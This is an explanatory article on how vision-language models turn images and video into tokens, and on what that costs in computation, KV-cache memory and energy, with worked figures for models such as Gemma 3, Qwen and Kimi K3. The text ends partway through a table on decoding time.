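# The energy and computing costs of vision-language models, and who can afford to build and run them

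## What happens inside a model when it reads an image or a video?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and produces text. People use VLMs to ask what a photograph shows, extract the figures from a scanned invoice, or find the moment in a recording when something happens. A VLM is built around a language model, the same kind of system that runs a text chatbot. A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. It cannot process pixels directly, so a VLM needs extra components that turn pictures into tokens. Running these components takes computation, and the tokens they produce add to the language model's work. Generating images or video is a different task that often takes more computation and energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues,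 2026) found that generating a video used roughly 10 to 100 times as much energy as generating an image.

Images and video are high-dimensional, meaning that it takes many numbers to represent them. A colour picture needs three numbers (red, green and blue) for every pixel, and a video needs that for every frame, so the total is frames × height × width × 3. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels takes 36 million numbers, and one minute of video at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames a second takes about 5 billion. A page of text with 3,000 characters takes about 3,000, one per character, so the photograph is as large as 12,000 pages and the minute of video as large as 1.7 million. Much of the image and video data is repetitive, since neighbouring pixels tend to look alike and so do neighbouring frames, and a VLM discards most of the repetition before the language model runs.

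### From the photograph to visual tokens

*Rocks, Pebbles and Sand* (Papaioannou and Doudali, 2026) gives the example of a user who uploads a photograph of a city street and types "Describe the architectural style of the buildings in this photo". A typical VLM handles that request in five steps.

The server first unpacks the uploaded file, which is usually compressed, into pixel values and resizes the picture to suit the model. This work normally runs on the server's ordinary processor (CPU), while the heavy arithmetic later on runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Slow preparation can delay every later step. With an 8-billion-parameter model (parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training), Chung and colleagues found that the CPU could not prepare images and video fast enough to keep the GPU supplied, even though the GPU had memory to spare. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization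 for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) describes the same problem with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 models. Xiaomi's engineers moved the resizing of images onto the GPU, and they split the unpacking of video into parallel pieces, which cut the delay in the encoding stage for a one-hour video from 156 seconds to 23.

Next, the vision encoder, a neural network, cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Gemma 3, a Google model whose parameters anyone can download, the encoder has about 417 million parameters, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). It cuts a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. The encoder's layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a pane of glass also carries information about the wall around it.

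A connector then converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words. In Gemma 3, the connector averages each block of four by four patches and multiplies the result by a matrix to give it the right length. That leaves 256 visual tokens, each representing an area of 56 by 56 pixels. Other designs keep one token per patch or use a small network that reduces any image to a fixed number of tokens, so the count for the same photograph varies widely between models. In their survey *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the best stage at which to reduce computation, because a token removed here needs no processing in any later step.

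Most VLMs reuse an encoder that somebody trained earlier for another purpose, but some do not. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes two exceptions: Kimi K3, whose encoder is trained from scratch alongside the language model, and models that have no encoder and feed patches almost directly to the language model. In the paper's controlled comparison, models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, with the largest gaps on charts and on text inside pictures, even after the researchers enlarged the language model by as many parameters as the encoder would have had.

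### Prefill, attention and the KV cache

The language model now receives a single sequence. For the street photograph in Gemma 3's format, this would be 256 visual tokens and roughly a dozen text tokens, about 268 in all. In a stage called prefill, the model processes the whole sequence at once before it writes anything.

A language model is a stack of near-identical layers, each with a feed-forward part and an attention part. The feed-forward part transforms every token's vector separately, while the attention part combines information across tokens. For each token, attention computes three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. It scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key with the current token's query, then adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to their scores. When the model processes the word "buildings" in the request, high scores on the visual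 tokens that cover the façades bring information from those parts of the photograph into the vector for that word. The vision encoder typically uses the same mechanism among its patches.

Since attention compares tokens with one another, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. With 268 tokens there are up to about 72,000 comparisons per layer. If the connector had passed on all 4,096 patches, there would be about 17 million. The effect of this quadratic growth is easy to overstate, because the feed-forward part of the model also does a lot of arithmetic, and that grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Steunou, Tevissen and El Yacoubi (2026) note in *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?* that the balance between the two depends on the model's width and on how many tokens the connector passes on. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian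 research centre imec, lists the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3-8B. With those dimensions, the comparisons overtake the rest of the arithmetic only at around 27,000 tokens. So for one photograph the computation needed for prefill rises roughly in line with the number of visual tokens, and the quadratic growth matters mainly for long videos or large sets of pictures.

During prefill the model also saves the key and value of every token at every layer. This store is the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the photograph and the question all over again for each new word of the answer. The saving in arithmetic comes at a price in memory. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the size as

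2 × bytes per number × head size × key-value heads × layers × tokens

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation. For LLaMA 2-13B, an older text model, a sequence of 8,192 tokens fills 6.7 gigabytes, about a quarter of the space that the model itself takes up. Newer models share keys and values between heads. Llama 3-8B needs about 131 kilobytes per token, so 256 visual tokens take up 34 megabytes and 4,096 would take up more than 500. Even with such sharing the cache gets large when pictures pile up: Zhang and colleagues put it at over 13 gigabytes for a 72-billion-parameter model that reads 20 images.

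### Writing the answer

Prefill ends by producing the first token of the answer, and decoding produces the rest one at a time. At each decoding step, the model runs only the newest token through its layers. Each layer compares that token's query with all the keys in its cache and adds the token's own key and value to the cache. *A Matter of Stages* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with a picture of a cat and the question "What animal?", which takes only a step or two of decoding. A description of a street's architecture could take several hundred.

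Prefill and decoding strain different parts of the chip. A GPU has one top speed for arithmetic and another for reading its memory. Engineers count arithmetic in FLOPs, which are single operations on decimal numbers. According to imec, the NVIDIA B200, a data-centre GPU, can do about 2.25 million billion FLOPs a second and read about 8 trillion bytes a second. That is about 280 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte.

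Suppose that chip runs an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, or 16 gigabytes. Each decoding step must read all 16 gigabytes, which takes 2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is about two FLOPs per parameter, or 16 billion FLOPs, and takes 7 millionths of a second. For a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and only faster memory would speed up the answer. In prefill, the chip reads the parameters once and applies them to every token in the sequence. At about 280 tokens, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and for longer sequences arithmetic speed is the limit. The street photograph, with 268 tokens, is almost exactly at this threshold, while a picture of a thousand tokens or more is well past it.

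Operators use the chip more efficiently during decoding by processing many requests together. The number of requests is the batch size. At each step, the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch, but it must also read a separate KV cache for each request. A large picture's visual tokens stay in that cache after prefill and add to memory traffic until the answer is complete.

Measurements on small models fit this account. *Quantization* stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, so the chip has less to read. *PlantVLM-Edge* (2026), a study of VLMs that diagnose crop disease, found that quantization only slightly reduced the time a 2-billion-parameter model took to produce its first token, from 130 milliseconds to between 116 and 124, as expected if memory were not the constraint. Part of the reason is that the vision encoder stayed at full precision throughout. In a larger model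 with 576 visual tokens, quantizing the parameters alone cut the time to first token by 10 to 23%, and also doing the arithmetic in 8 bits brought the total reduction to 46%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that memory can slow prefill too when there are very many visual tokens, because the chip can spend a long time writing the KV cache. Models too big for one GPU are also slowed because the chips have to exchange results. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* counts that network time separately from arithmetic and memory time.

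Video goes through the same steps after software chooses which frames to keep. Papaioannou and Doudali ran text, image and video requests through several VLMs, one request at a time. Text requests left about 10 to 10,000 tokens in the cache, image requests 1,000 to 10,000, and video requests often 10,000 to 100,000 or more. The first output token typically arrived within a tenth of a second for text, within a second for images and after one to ten seconds for video.

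### Counting computation and energy

FLOPs measure how much arithmetic a job involves. Laboratories rent or buy time on chips, usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. At its top speed, a B200 would do about 8 billion billion FLOPs in that time, though real jobs run slower.

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second, and a watt-hour is the energy it uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A 10-watt LED bulb uses 10 joules every second and 10 watt-hours every hour. Chung and colleagues measured an average of 184 joules of GPU energy for a text-only chat response, enough to run that bulb for about 18 seconds.

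FLOPs don't reliably predict how many joules a request uses, partly because a GPU draws power even while it waits. The NVIDIA A100 tested in *Modality Inflation* (Moghadampanah, Rezaei Shahmirzadi and colleagues, 2025) drew about 80 watts when idle and about 400 at full load. Sun and colleagues gave encoding, prefill and decoding a GPU each and sent in four requests a second. The encoding GPU was busy less than 7% of the time but still drew 107 watts on average, compared with 262 for the decoding GPU, which was busy almost constantly. Researchers who want to know how much energy a request uses therefore measure it at the GPU.

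### Paying once and paying every time

A model is trained once, but it uses computing power every time it handles a request. During training, the model reads an enormous number of examples, and after each batch the computer also works backwards through the model to adjust its parameters. This takes far more memory than running the model. For a 13-billion-parameter text model, How To Scale Your Model estimates that training takes about 40 gigabytes for the parameters, 100 gigabytes for the records that guide the adjustments, and some 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results. Running the same model takes 26 gigabytes plus the KV cache.

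The compute used to train a VLM is hard to count because the model often contains parts that someone else has already trained. Brown and colleagues propose *lifetime compute*, the total FLOPs of every training stage behind the final model, including any earlier training of the vision encoder or the language model. Their main experiments built VLMs around language models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the largest lifetime compute was 2.9 × 10²² FLOPs. That is about 3,600 GPU-hours on a B200 at peak speed, and more in practice.

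Prefill for the street photograph takes about 2 trillion FLOPs on a 4-billion-parameter language model, so the training run equals the prefill of about 13 billion such requests. A university group that trains a model of this size and asks it a few thousand questions will use nearly all of its computing on training. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the cost of answering requests can overtake the cost of training, and sooner than the FLOP count suggests, because decoding occupies a chip for much longer than its small amount of arithmetic implies.

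## Why does a larger or sharper image cost more to process?

A larger image takes more computing to process because most models cut it into more patches and turn it into more visual tokens. Developers choose the rule that sets the number of tokens. It usually depends only on the image's width and height, so a photograph of a blank wall takes as many tokens as a newspaper page of the same dimensions. *RVLM* (2026) proposes grouping similar-looking patches to avoid that waste, but the best-known open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) still count by area. They resize every image to a fixed size, cut it into tiles, or process it near its original size.

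### From image size to token count

Resizing every image to one fixed size gives every image the same count:

tokens = (working side ÷ patch side)² ÷ patches per token

Gemma 3 resizes an image to 896 × 896 pixels, divides it into 14 × 14-pixel patches, and merges every 16 patches into one token, which gives (896 ÷ 14)² ÷ 16 = 256 tokens. A thumbnail and a 12-megapixel photograph therefore both become 256 tokens. Operators can predict how much computing each image needs, but resizing removes most of the photograph's detail before the encoder runs.

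Tiling keeps more detail while using the same kind of fixed-size encoder. The software makes a small overview of the whole picture, cuts a larger copy into tiles, and runs the encoder on each view separately:

tokens = (1 + number of tiles) × tokens per view

*EviViT* (2026) describes a model whose encoder cuts each 384 by 384 pixel view into 27 by 27 patches. An overview and four tiles make 5 × 729 = 3,645 tokens, and separator tokens bring the total to 3,650. Such models allow only certain grids of tiles, so the token count rises in jumps as images get larger.

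A model that works near native size lets the grid of patches grow with the image. The connector then usually merges each block of two by two patches into one token:

tokens = ⌊H ÷ (p × s)⌋ × ⌊W ÷ (p × s)⌋

Here H and W are the image's height and width in pixels, p is the side of a patch in pixels, s is the number of patches merged along each side, and the brackets mean rounding down. In Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, p is 14 and s is 2, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 8 × 8 = 64 tokens, and one of 896 by 896 gives 32 × 32 = 1,024. Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, counted 73 and 1,033 tokens for these models. Both counts are nine more than the formula gives, presumably because they include markers around the image. For the fixed-size models Gemma 3 and InternVL3, the count stayed at 265 over the same range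 of image sizes.

Developers have been moving towards processing images at their native size. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) attributes this shift to the limits of encoders trained at a fixed size to match pictures with captions, which are often too coarse for reading text or recognising fine detail. GPUs work best on batches of identical size, so images of many shapes are awkward to process together. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an encoder that solves this with NaViT, a packing method that puts patches from differently sized images into one sequence.

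### The rule in a leading open-weight model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. When it launched in October, it scored 55 on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) says no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot built the model on the same base as Kimi K3 and mainly changed the later stages of training, so it very likely counts tokens the same way K3 does.

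K3's encoder uses 14-pixel patches. *GroundAnything* (2026), which builds a smaller model around that encoder, merges them two by two, so 4,096 patches become 1,024 tokens and each token covers a 28-pixel square, as in Qwen2-VL. Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 have a limit of 16,384 patches per image, which is 4,096 tokens or about 3.2 million pixels, according to Hugging Face's *KimiK-2.5, KimiK-2.6, KimiK-2.7* documentation. A proposed code change for K3 on Hugging Face has the same limit for each frame of a video. The software shrinks anything larger. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would need about 15,000 tokens at full size, so the software reduces it to roughly 2,070 by 1,550 pixels and about 4,000 tokens.

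Alibaba's newer models use slightly larger squares. In Qwen3.8, according to *ResVision* (Guojian Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a patch is 16 pixels wide and a token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so an 800 by 800 image takes about 625 tokens. The earlier Qwen3-VL uses the same square and keeps every image between 64 and 16,384 tokens, according to its settings as reproduced by a model on Hugging Face. The table applies three of these rules to the same images.

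| Rule | 224 × 224 pixels | 896 × 896 pixels | 4,000 × 3,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: fixed size | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Kimi K2.5: 28-pixel squares, at most 4,096 tokens | 64 | 1,024 | about 4,000 |
| Qwen3-VL: 32-pixel squares, 64 to 16,384 tokens | 64 | 784 | about 11,700 |

### Why two models can differ tenfold on the same image

Under these rules, the phone photograph takes about 45 times as many tokens in Qwen3-VL as in Gemma 3. Token counts also differ widely for small images. Moghadampanah and colleagues gave several models the same 512 by 512 image. LLaVA-OneVision, which uses tiles, produced about 3,700 tokens, which fits an overview and four tiles. By the formula above, Qwen2.5-VL makes 18 × 18 = 324 tokens from that image, and Gemma 3 makes 256.

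Two choices account for most of the gap. LLaVA-OneVision enlarges the picture, so its encoder processes five views totalling about 737,000 pixels, compared with 262,000 in the original. It also passes on one token per patch, while Qwen2.5-VL merges four patches into each token and Gemma 3 merges sixteen.

Smaller patches also produce more tokens. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) compared vision encoders on the images from eight document benchmarks, running each encoder at the input size used in its original training. The average ranged from 196 tokens per image, for an encoder that shrinks every page to 224 by 224 pixels, to 4,096, for one that resizes it to 1,024 by 1,024. Encoders that kept the original image size averaged 825 tokens with 16-pixel patches and 1,082, or 31% more, with 14-pixel patches. An encoder with 8-pixel patches produced 2,304 tokens from a 384-pixel image, more than twice as many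 as an encoder with 16-pixel patches produced from a 512-pixel image.

### How computation grows with the number of tokens

For each layer of the vision encoder or the language model, Steunou and colleagues give the amount of arithmetic in proportion to:

feed-forward part: N × d × f

attention part: N × d² + N² × d

N is the number of patches or tokens in the sequence, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token), and f is the larger width to which the feed-forward part temporarily expands each vector. Computing queries, keys and values takes N × d² work, and the feed-forward part takes N × d × f. Both grow in proportion to N, while comparing the tokens with one another takes N² × d, which grows with the square of N. Dividing all three terms by N × d leaves d + f for the linear work and N for the quadratic work. The quadratic part therefore matters only once the sequence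 is long compared with the model's width, so wider models can take longer sequences before it does.

The dimensions of K3's encoder show where that point lies. *GroundAnything* lists a width of 1,024, attention vectors with 1,536 numbers in total and a feed-forward width of 4,096. For each patch, one layer needs:

- 4 × 1,024 × 1,536, or 6.3 million, multiplications to compute the query, key and value and to convert the result back;
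- 2 × 1,024 × 4,096, or 8.4 million, multiplications in the feed-forward part;
- 2 × 1,536, or 3,072, multiplications for every patch with which it is compared.

The first two items add up to 14.7 million whatever the size of the image. Dividing that by 3,072 gives about 4,800 patches, the point at which the quadratic part overtakes the rest if every patch attends to every other. An image of about 970 by 970 pixels has that many patches, so the quadratic part matters in the encoder even for ordinary photographs.

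The language model is much wider and receives a quarter as many tokens, so its threshold is far higher, around 27,000 tokens for Llama 3-8B. The table below gives the computation for reading one image with K3's encoder paired with a language model of that size, counting each multiplication and each addition as one FLOP. Each row's image has four times as many pixels as the one above.

| Image (pixels) | Patches | Visual tokens | Encoder (trillion FLOPs) | Language model prefill (trillion FLOPs) | Total |
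|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 256 | 64 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 448 × 448 | 1,024 | 256 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 896 × 896 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 20.9 |
| 1,792 × 1,792 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 57.5 | 66.0 | 123.5 |

Successive steps down the table multiply the total computation by about 4.1, 4.5 and 5.9, whereas growth with the square of the token count would multiply it by 16 each time. Only one term in the formula grows with that square, and for a single image it is rarely the largest part of the total. The total does grow roughly with the square of the image's side length, because doubling both the width and the height quadruples the number of pixels. The squared term has a clear effect in the encoder, whose share of the total rises from about a fifth for the smallest image to almost half for the largest. For the largest image, comparisons between patches make up 77% of the encoder's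 arithmetic.

Tiling avoids much of that growth, because the encoder compares patches only within a tile. If the same encoder processed the 16,384 patches of the largest image as 16 separate tiles, its work would fall from 57.5 trillion FLOPs to about 16 trillion. But the encoder could no longer relate objects in different tiles, so the language model would have to do that.

K3's language model is even less affected by the quadratic growth of attention. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use a form of linear attention called KDA. These layers keep a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing every pair, so their computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The other 24 layers compare every pair. The model uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any given token, and if its attention vectors are as wide as its other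 vectors (7,168 numbers), the quadratic part of the computation would overtake the rest at around 300,000 tokens, or more than 70 images of the largest size.

Zhan and colleagues also found that the response times of small VLMs to single images on a laptop GPU grew roughly linearly with the number of input tokens. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each extra token added about 0.67 milliseconds. Going from a 224-pixel to an 896-pixel image adds 960 tokens, or roughly 0.6 seconds.

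### What a model misses at low resolution

Fixed-size models save computation by discarding pixels, and no later step can recover the lost detail. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. Lower-case letters in 10-point type are about 20 pixels high in the scan and about 5 pixels high after Gemma 3's resizing. Each of the 256 visual tokens then has to represent about 30 characters spread over about four lines of text. Distant objects lose detail in the same way. A pedestrian 60 pixels tall and 20 pixels wide in the phone photograph shrinks to about 18 by 4 pixels, less than a third of the width of one patch.

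Keeping every pixel doesn't guarantee that the model can use the detail. *ResVision* tested this on Qwen3.8's encoder by trying to reconstruct parts of an image from its visual tokens with a simple linear method. Reconstruction fell below the researchers' threshold for patterns that repeat more often than about once every 42 pixels (0.77 times per token). Vectors taken before the encoder's layers ran held patterns 20 times finer.

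A model can also miscount small objects when several share a token. The researchers placed between 6 and 20 clear shapes in a strip ten tokens wide and asked the model to count them. It was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer than ten shapes, 27% of the time with exactly ten, and never with twelve or more. Yet a simple classifier read the correct number from the visual tokens every time, so the language model had received the information but failed to use it. The model probably counts by moving its attention along the row, about one token per object, and runs out of tokens.

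This explains why enlarging a picture can improve the answer even though it adds no information. In one photograph, a shoe with four white stripes covered two tokens, and Qwen3.8 counted three stripes. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph to four times its original width and height, the shoe covered eight tokens and the model counted four stripes. The enlargement also multiplied the photograph's total number of tokens by 16.

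How much the extra tokens improve accuracy depends on the task. In one experiment, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answered 11,221 questions from 29 benchmarks, first with each image at its native size and then with every image resized to about 4,096 visual tokens. The average prompt grew about fourfold, from 1,389 to 5,575 tokens, and average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.1%. All of the gain came from benchmarks that depend on fine detail, such as charts, counting and spatial puzzles, where accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.4%. On general, medical and world-knowledge questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 69.9% to 69.7%.

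The test started from each image's native size rather than a shrunken copy, so it may understate the loss from low resolution. A model that reduces a scanned page to 256 tokens could lose much more than 2 points.

Using more tokens can also lower accuracy. When the researchers sized each image by how much fine detail it contained, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 75.5% with an average of 3,352 tokens, slightly better than with 5,575. The same method raised Kimi K3's average score by only 0.7 points. K3 gained 19 points on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, but lost almost 8 on WorldVQA, a test of world knowledge. In a separate test on five benchmarks of fine visual detail, where K3 could also zoom in on parts of a picture, its accuracy fell from 78.7% with 2,048 tokens per image to 73.6% with 5,120.

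## Why does video cost so much more than a single image?

A VLM reads a video as a series of still pictures, so the rules that set an image's token count apply again to every frame:

tokens = duration × frames per second × tokens per frame ÷ frames merged into one

Doubling a video's length, its frame rate or the number of tokens per frame doubles the total number of tokens. Cameras commonly record 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour. Qwen3-VL uses one token per 32-pixel square, which comes to 880 for a 720p frame (1,280 by 720 pixels), so reading every frame of an hour-long video would take 95 million tokens. Developers reduce this total in four ways.

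**Sampling.** Software keeps two frames a second or fewer and drops the rest before the vision encoder runs. Steunou and colleagues point out that this saves work in every later stage, but that no later stage can recover a dropped frame. Most dropped frames are nearly identical to their neighbours, but sampling at one frame a second can miss a gesture that lasts half a second.

Alibaba's Qwen models merge the same small square from two consecutive frames into one patch. This halves the number of visual tokens, and it also halves the encoder's work because the merge happens before the encoder's layers.

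A video frame usually gets fewer tokens than a photograph. Google's Gemma 4 uses 70 tokens for each frame, according to *KeyRec* (Chen, Rong and colleagues, 2026), whereas Gemma 3 uses 256 for a still image.

Many systems cap the number of frames or pixels, however long the video is. *Linear Scaling Video VLMs for Long Video Understanding* (Eyzaguirre, Wu and Niebles, 2026) follows a common test protocol of one frame a second, up to 512 frames. A video of eight and a half minutes reaches that limit. A two-hour film takes no more computing to process, but its sampled frames are about 14 seconds apart.

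### One hour of 720p video

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in April 2026, shows how much a cap matters. Keras' *Qwen3_5VideoConverter* documentation gives the rule for the closely related Qwen3.5: each token covers a 32-pixel square, as in Qwen3-VL, in two consecutive frames. At one frame a second and full resolution, the count for an hour is:

- 3,600 frames, which make 1,800 pairs;
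- 1,280 ÷ 32 = 40 squares across and 720 ÷ 32 = 22 squares down (rounding down), or 880 tokens per pair;
- 1,800 × 880 = 1,584,000 tokens.

The hour of video contains more tokens than the model can handle at once, a limit called its context length. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-27B* page lists a context length of 262,144 tokens, and even the extended limit of 1,010,000 is too small.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos While They Reason?*, ran the same model with a cap of 768 frames and 230,400 pixels per frame. Under that cap, the same hour gives:

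- 768 frames, one every 4.7 seconds, which make 384 pairs;
- frames of 640 by 360 pixels, a quarter of the original area, which hold 20 × 11 = 220 tokens per pair;
- 384 × 220 = 84,480 tokens.

The median prompt in their tests on lectures and hour-long videos was 89,000 to 90,000 tokens, including the question and the time labels, so the calculation is close to what the model received. The cap cuts the total almost 19-fold, by dropping frames (a factor of 4.7) and shrinking the rest (a factor of 4). The capped total is still 96 times the 880 tokens that a single 720p picture needs.

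Operators can set the cap much lower. By default, Qwen3-VL's video software allows about 25 million pixels, or 12,288 tokens, for the whole video. With 768 frames, each frame is about 240 by 136 pixels, the size of a thumbnail.

Published totals vary because their assumptions differ. *MEMDREAMER* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of over 1.6 million tokens for a two-hour video at one frame a second, about the same as the uncapped calculation gives for one hour. That is some 220 tokens per frame, half as many as full 720p resolution takes under Qwen's rule. The table shows how the total for one hour changes with the model and its settings. The Qwen2.5-VL settings and InternVL3's 256 tokens per frame come from *Going Down Memory Lane* (Agarwal, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on KV-cache memory.

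| Model and settings | Visual tokens for one hour |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 1 frame a second at 720p, no cap | 1,584,000 |
| Gemma 4, 1 frame a second, 70 tokens per frame | 252,000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1 frame every 2 seconds, 200 to 256 tokens per pair | 180,000 to 230,400 |
| InternVL3-8B, at most 512 frames, 256 tokens per frame | about 131,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, at most 768 frames of 230,400 pixels | 84,480 |

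### Prefill grows faster than the video

For a long video, the computation in prefill grows faster than the number of tokens. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3-8B, this begins at around 27,000 tokens, and even the capped hour of video has three times as many.

For such a model, prefill for one 720p image takes about 13 trillion FLOPs. The capped hour of video has 96 times as many tokens but takes about 4,900 trillion FLOPs, nearly 400 times as much. The uncapped hour would take about 1.3 million trillion. At its top speed, a B200 would need ten minutes for the uncapped hour and two seconds for the capped one.

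Eyzaguirre and colleagues describe the same growth frame by frame. Each new frame attends to all earlier ones, so the hundredth frame takes more computation than the tenth, and the total grows with the square of the number of frames. They give the example of a self-driving car, which becomes harder to query the longer it has been on the road. Their method limits what each new frame can attend to, so the total grows in proportion to the video's length.

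Some newer models avoid part of this growth. In Qwen3.6-27B, according to Li and colleagues, only 16 of the 64 layers compare every pair of tokens. The other 48 keep a running summary of fixed size, much as most layers of Kimi K3 do.

The vision encoder's work usually grows more slowly. Steunou and colleagues note that if an encoder handles each frame separately, its work is proportional to the number of frames. The work grows quadratically only if the encoder compares patches across the whole video at once.

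### How much memory the video takes

For video, Agarwal and colleagues write the size of the KV cache as

2 × layers × frames × tokens per frame × key-value heads × head size × 2 bytes

The formula for the size of the key-value cache is the same for video as for text, except that the token count is the number of frames times the tokens per frame. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 7 billion parameters, 28 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head size of 128. Each token takes 2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 bytes, where the first 2 counts the key and the value and the last is the number of bytes for each stored number. An hour of video at half a frame a second has 1,800 frames, which the model merges into 900 pairs, and the formula counts each pair as one frame. The cache takes 10.3 gigabytes with 200 tokens per pair and 13.2 with 256. The model's parameters take about 14 gigabytes at the same precision,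 so an hour of video can need nearly as much memory as the model itself.

Measurements on long videos support the formula. The model's cache grew by 11.1 gigabytes per hour, and the 3-billion-parameter version's grew by 7.1.

The cache memory needed per token depends more on a model's design than on its size. Qwen3.6-27B has almost four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-7B but needs only 65,536 bytes per token, because just 16 of its layers keep a cache. It would need 5.5 gigabytes for the capped hour from the earlier calculation and 104 for the uncapped hour. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking keeps a cache in all 64 layers and needs four times as much per token, so the capped hour would take 22 gigabytes and the uncapped hour 415, more than two B200s can hold.

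Since each request has its own cache, memory also limits how many requests a server can handle at once. Li and colleagues estimate that a server with eight B200s could hold 233 to 465 of their video requests at a time, depending on video length. A text request of a thousand tokens would use about a ninetieth of the memory of one of the longer video requests.

Total memory use can rise much faster than the cache. The *KeyRec* test ran Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, on a benchmark of long videos and recorded the peak, including the model's parameters and the vision encoding:

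| Frames | Visual tokens | Time to first token | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,480 | 5.7 seconds | 17.1 GiB |
| 256 | 17,920 | 26.6 seconds | 39.2 GiB |
| 512 | 35,840 | – | ran out of memory |

For an hour-long video, 256 frames is only one frame every 14 seconds. Four times as many frames took 4.6 times as long, which is close to proportional, as expected below 27,000 tokens.

The KV cache accounts for little of the extra memory. Going from 64 to 256 frames added 13,440 tokens and 22 GiB, but at Llama 3-8B's 131 kilobytes per token, the cache for those tokens would take less than 2 GiB. A likely cause of the rest is software that stores the full table of attention scores, which grows with the square of the number of tokens. Eyzaguirre and colleagues note that more efficient attention software keeps peak memory manageable on very long sequences. The *KeyRec* figures therefore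 apply to one ordinary set-up, and a better one might fit 512 frames on the same chip. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the visual tokens, 512 frames fitted in 18.9 GiB.

Storing the cache lets a model answer several questions about a video after processing it once. Agarwal and colleagues timed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on an H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, with a 60-minute video and 100 questions. The vision encoder took 102 seconds, filling the cache took 74, and writing all 100 answers took 145, or about a second and a half each. Without the stored cache, the model would have had to repeat the first two steps, which took about three minutes, for every question. Their method speeds up the processing by letting each frame attend only to recent ones, and it looks up a selection of frames for each answer.

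### Each written token reads the video again

The chip reads the whole KV cache, including the entries for every visual token, at each decoding step. Doubling the length of either the video or the answer therefore doubles that memory traffic.

Answering questions about video takes a lot of computing when the model reasons first. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B generated an average of more than 3,000 tokens for each multiple-choice question about a video, and most of them were reasoning.

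Li and colleagues estimate the cost with an equation for the decoding time T of one request:

T = D × [2N ÷ (F × u) + s ÷ (W × v)] + A × b ÷ (W × v)

- D is the number of tokens the model writes.
- N is the number of parameters, 27 billion, and each takes about two FLOPs per token.
- F is the chip's top arithmetic speed, 2.25 million billion FLOPs a second for a B200, and u is the share of it that the software achieves, set at 0.40.
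- s is the size of the running summaries in the 48 layers without a cache, 78 megabytes.
- W is the chip's top memory speed, 8 trillion bytes a second, and v is the share achieved, set at 0.70.
- A is the number of cached tokens read, added up over all decoding steps.
- b is the size of the cache per token, 65,536 bytes.

The part in square brackets is the same for every token the model writes, regardless of the video's length, while the last part grows with the video. The calculation below is for one decoding step with 45,000 video tokens in the cache, about the median prompt in the tests on short films. A microsecond is a millionth of a second.

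| Part of the step | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 54 billion FLOPs ÷ 0.9 million billion a second | 60 microseconds |
| Reading the running summaries | 78 megabytes ÷ 5.6 trillion bytes a second | 14 microseconds |
| Reading the video's cache | 45,000 × 65,536 bytes ÷ 5.6 trillion bytes a second | about 530 microseconds |

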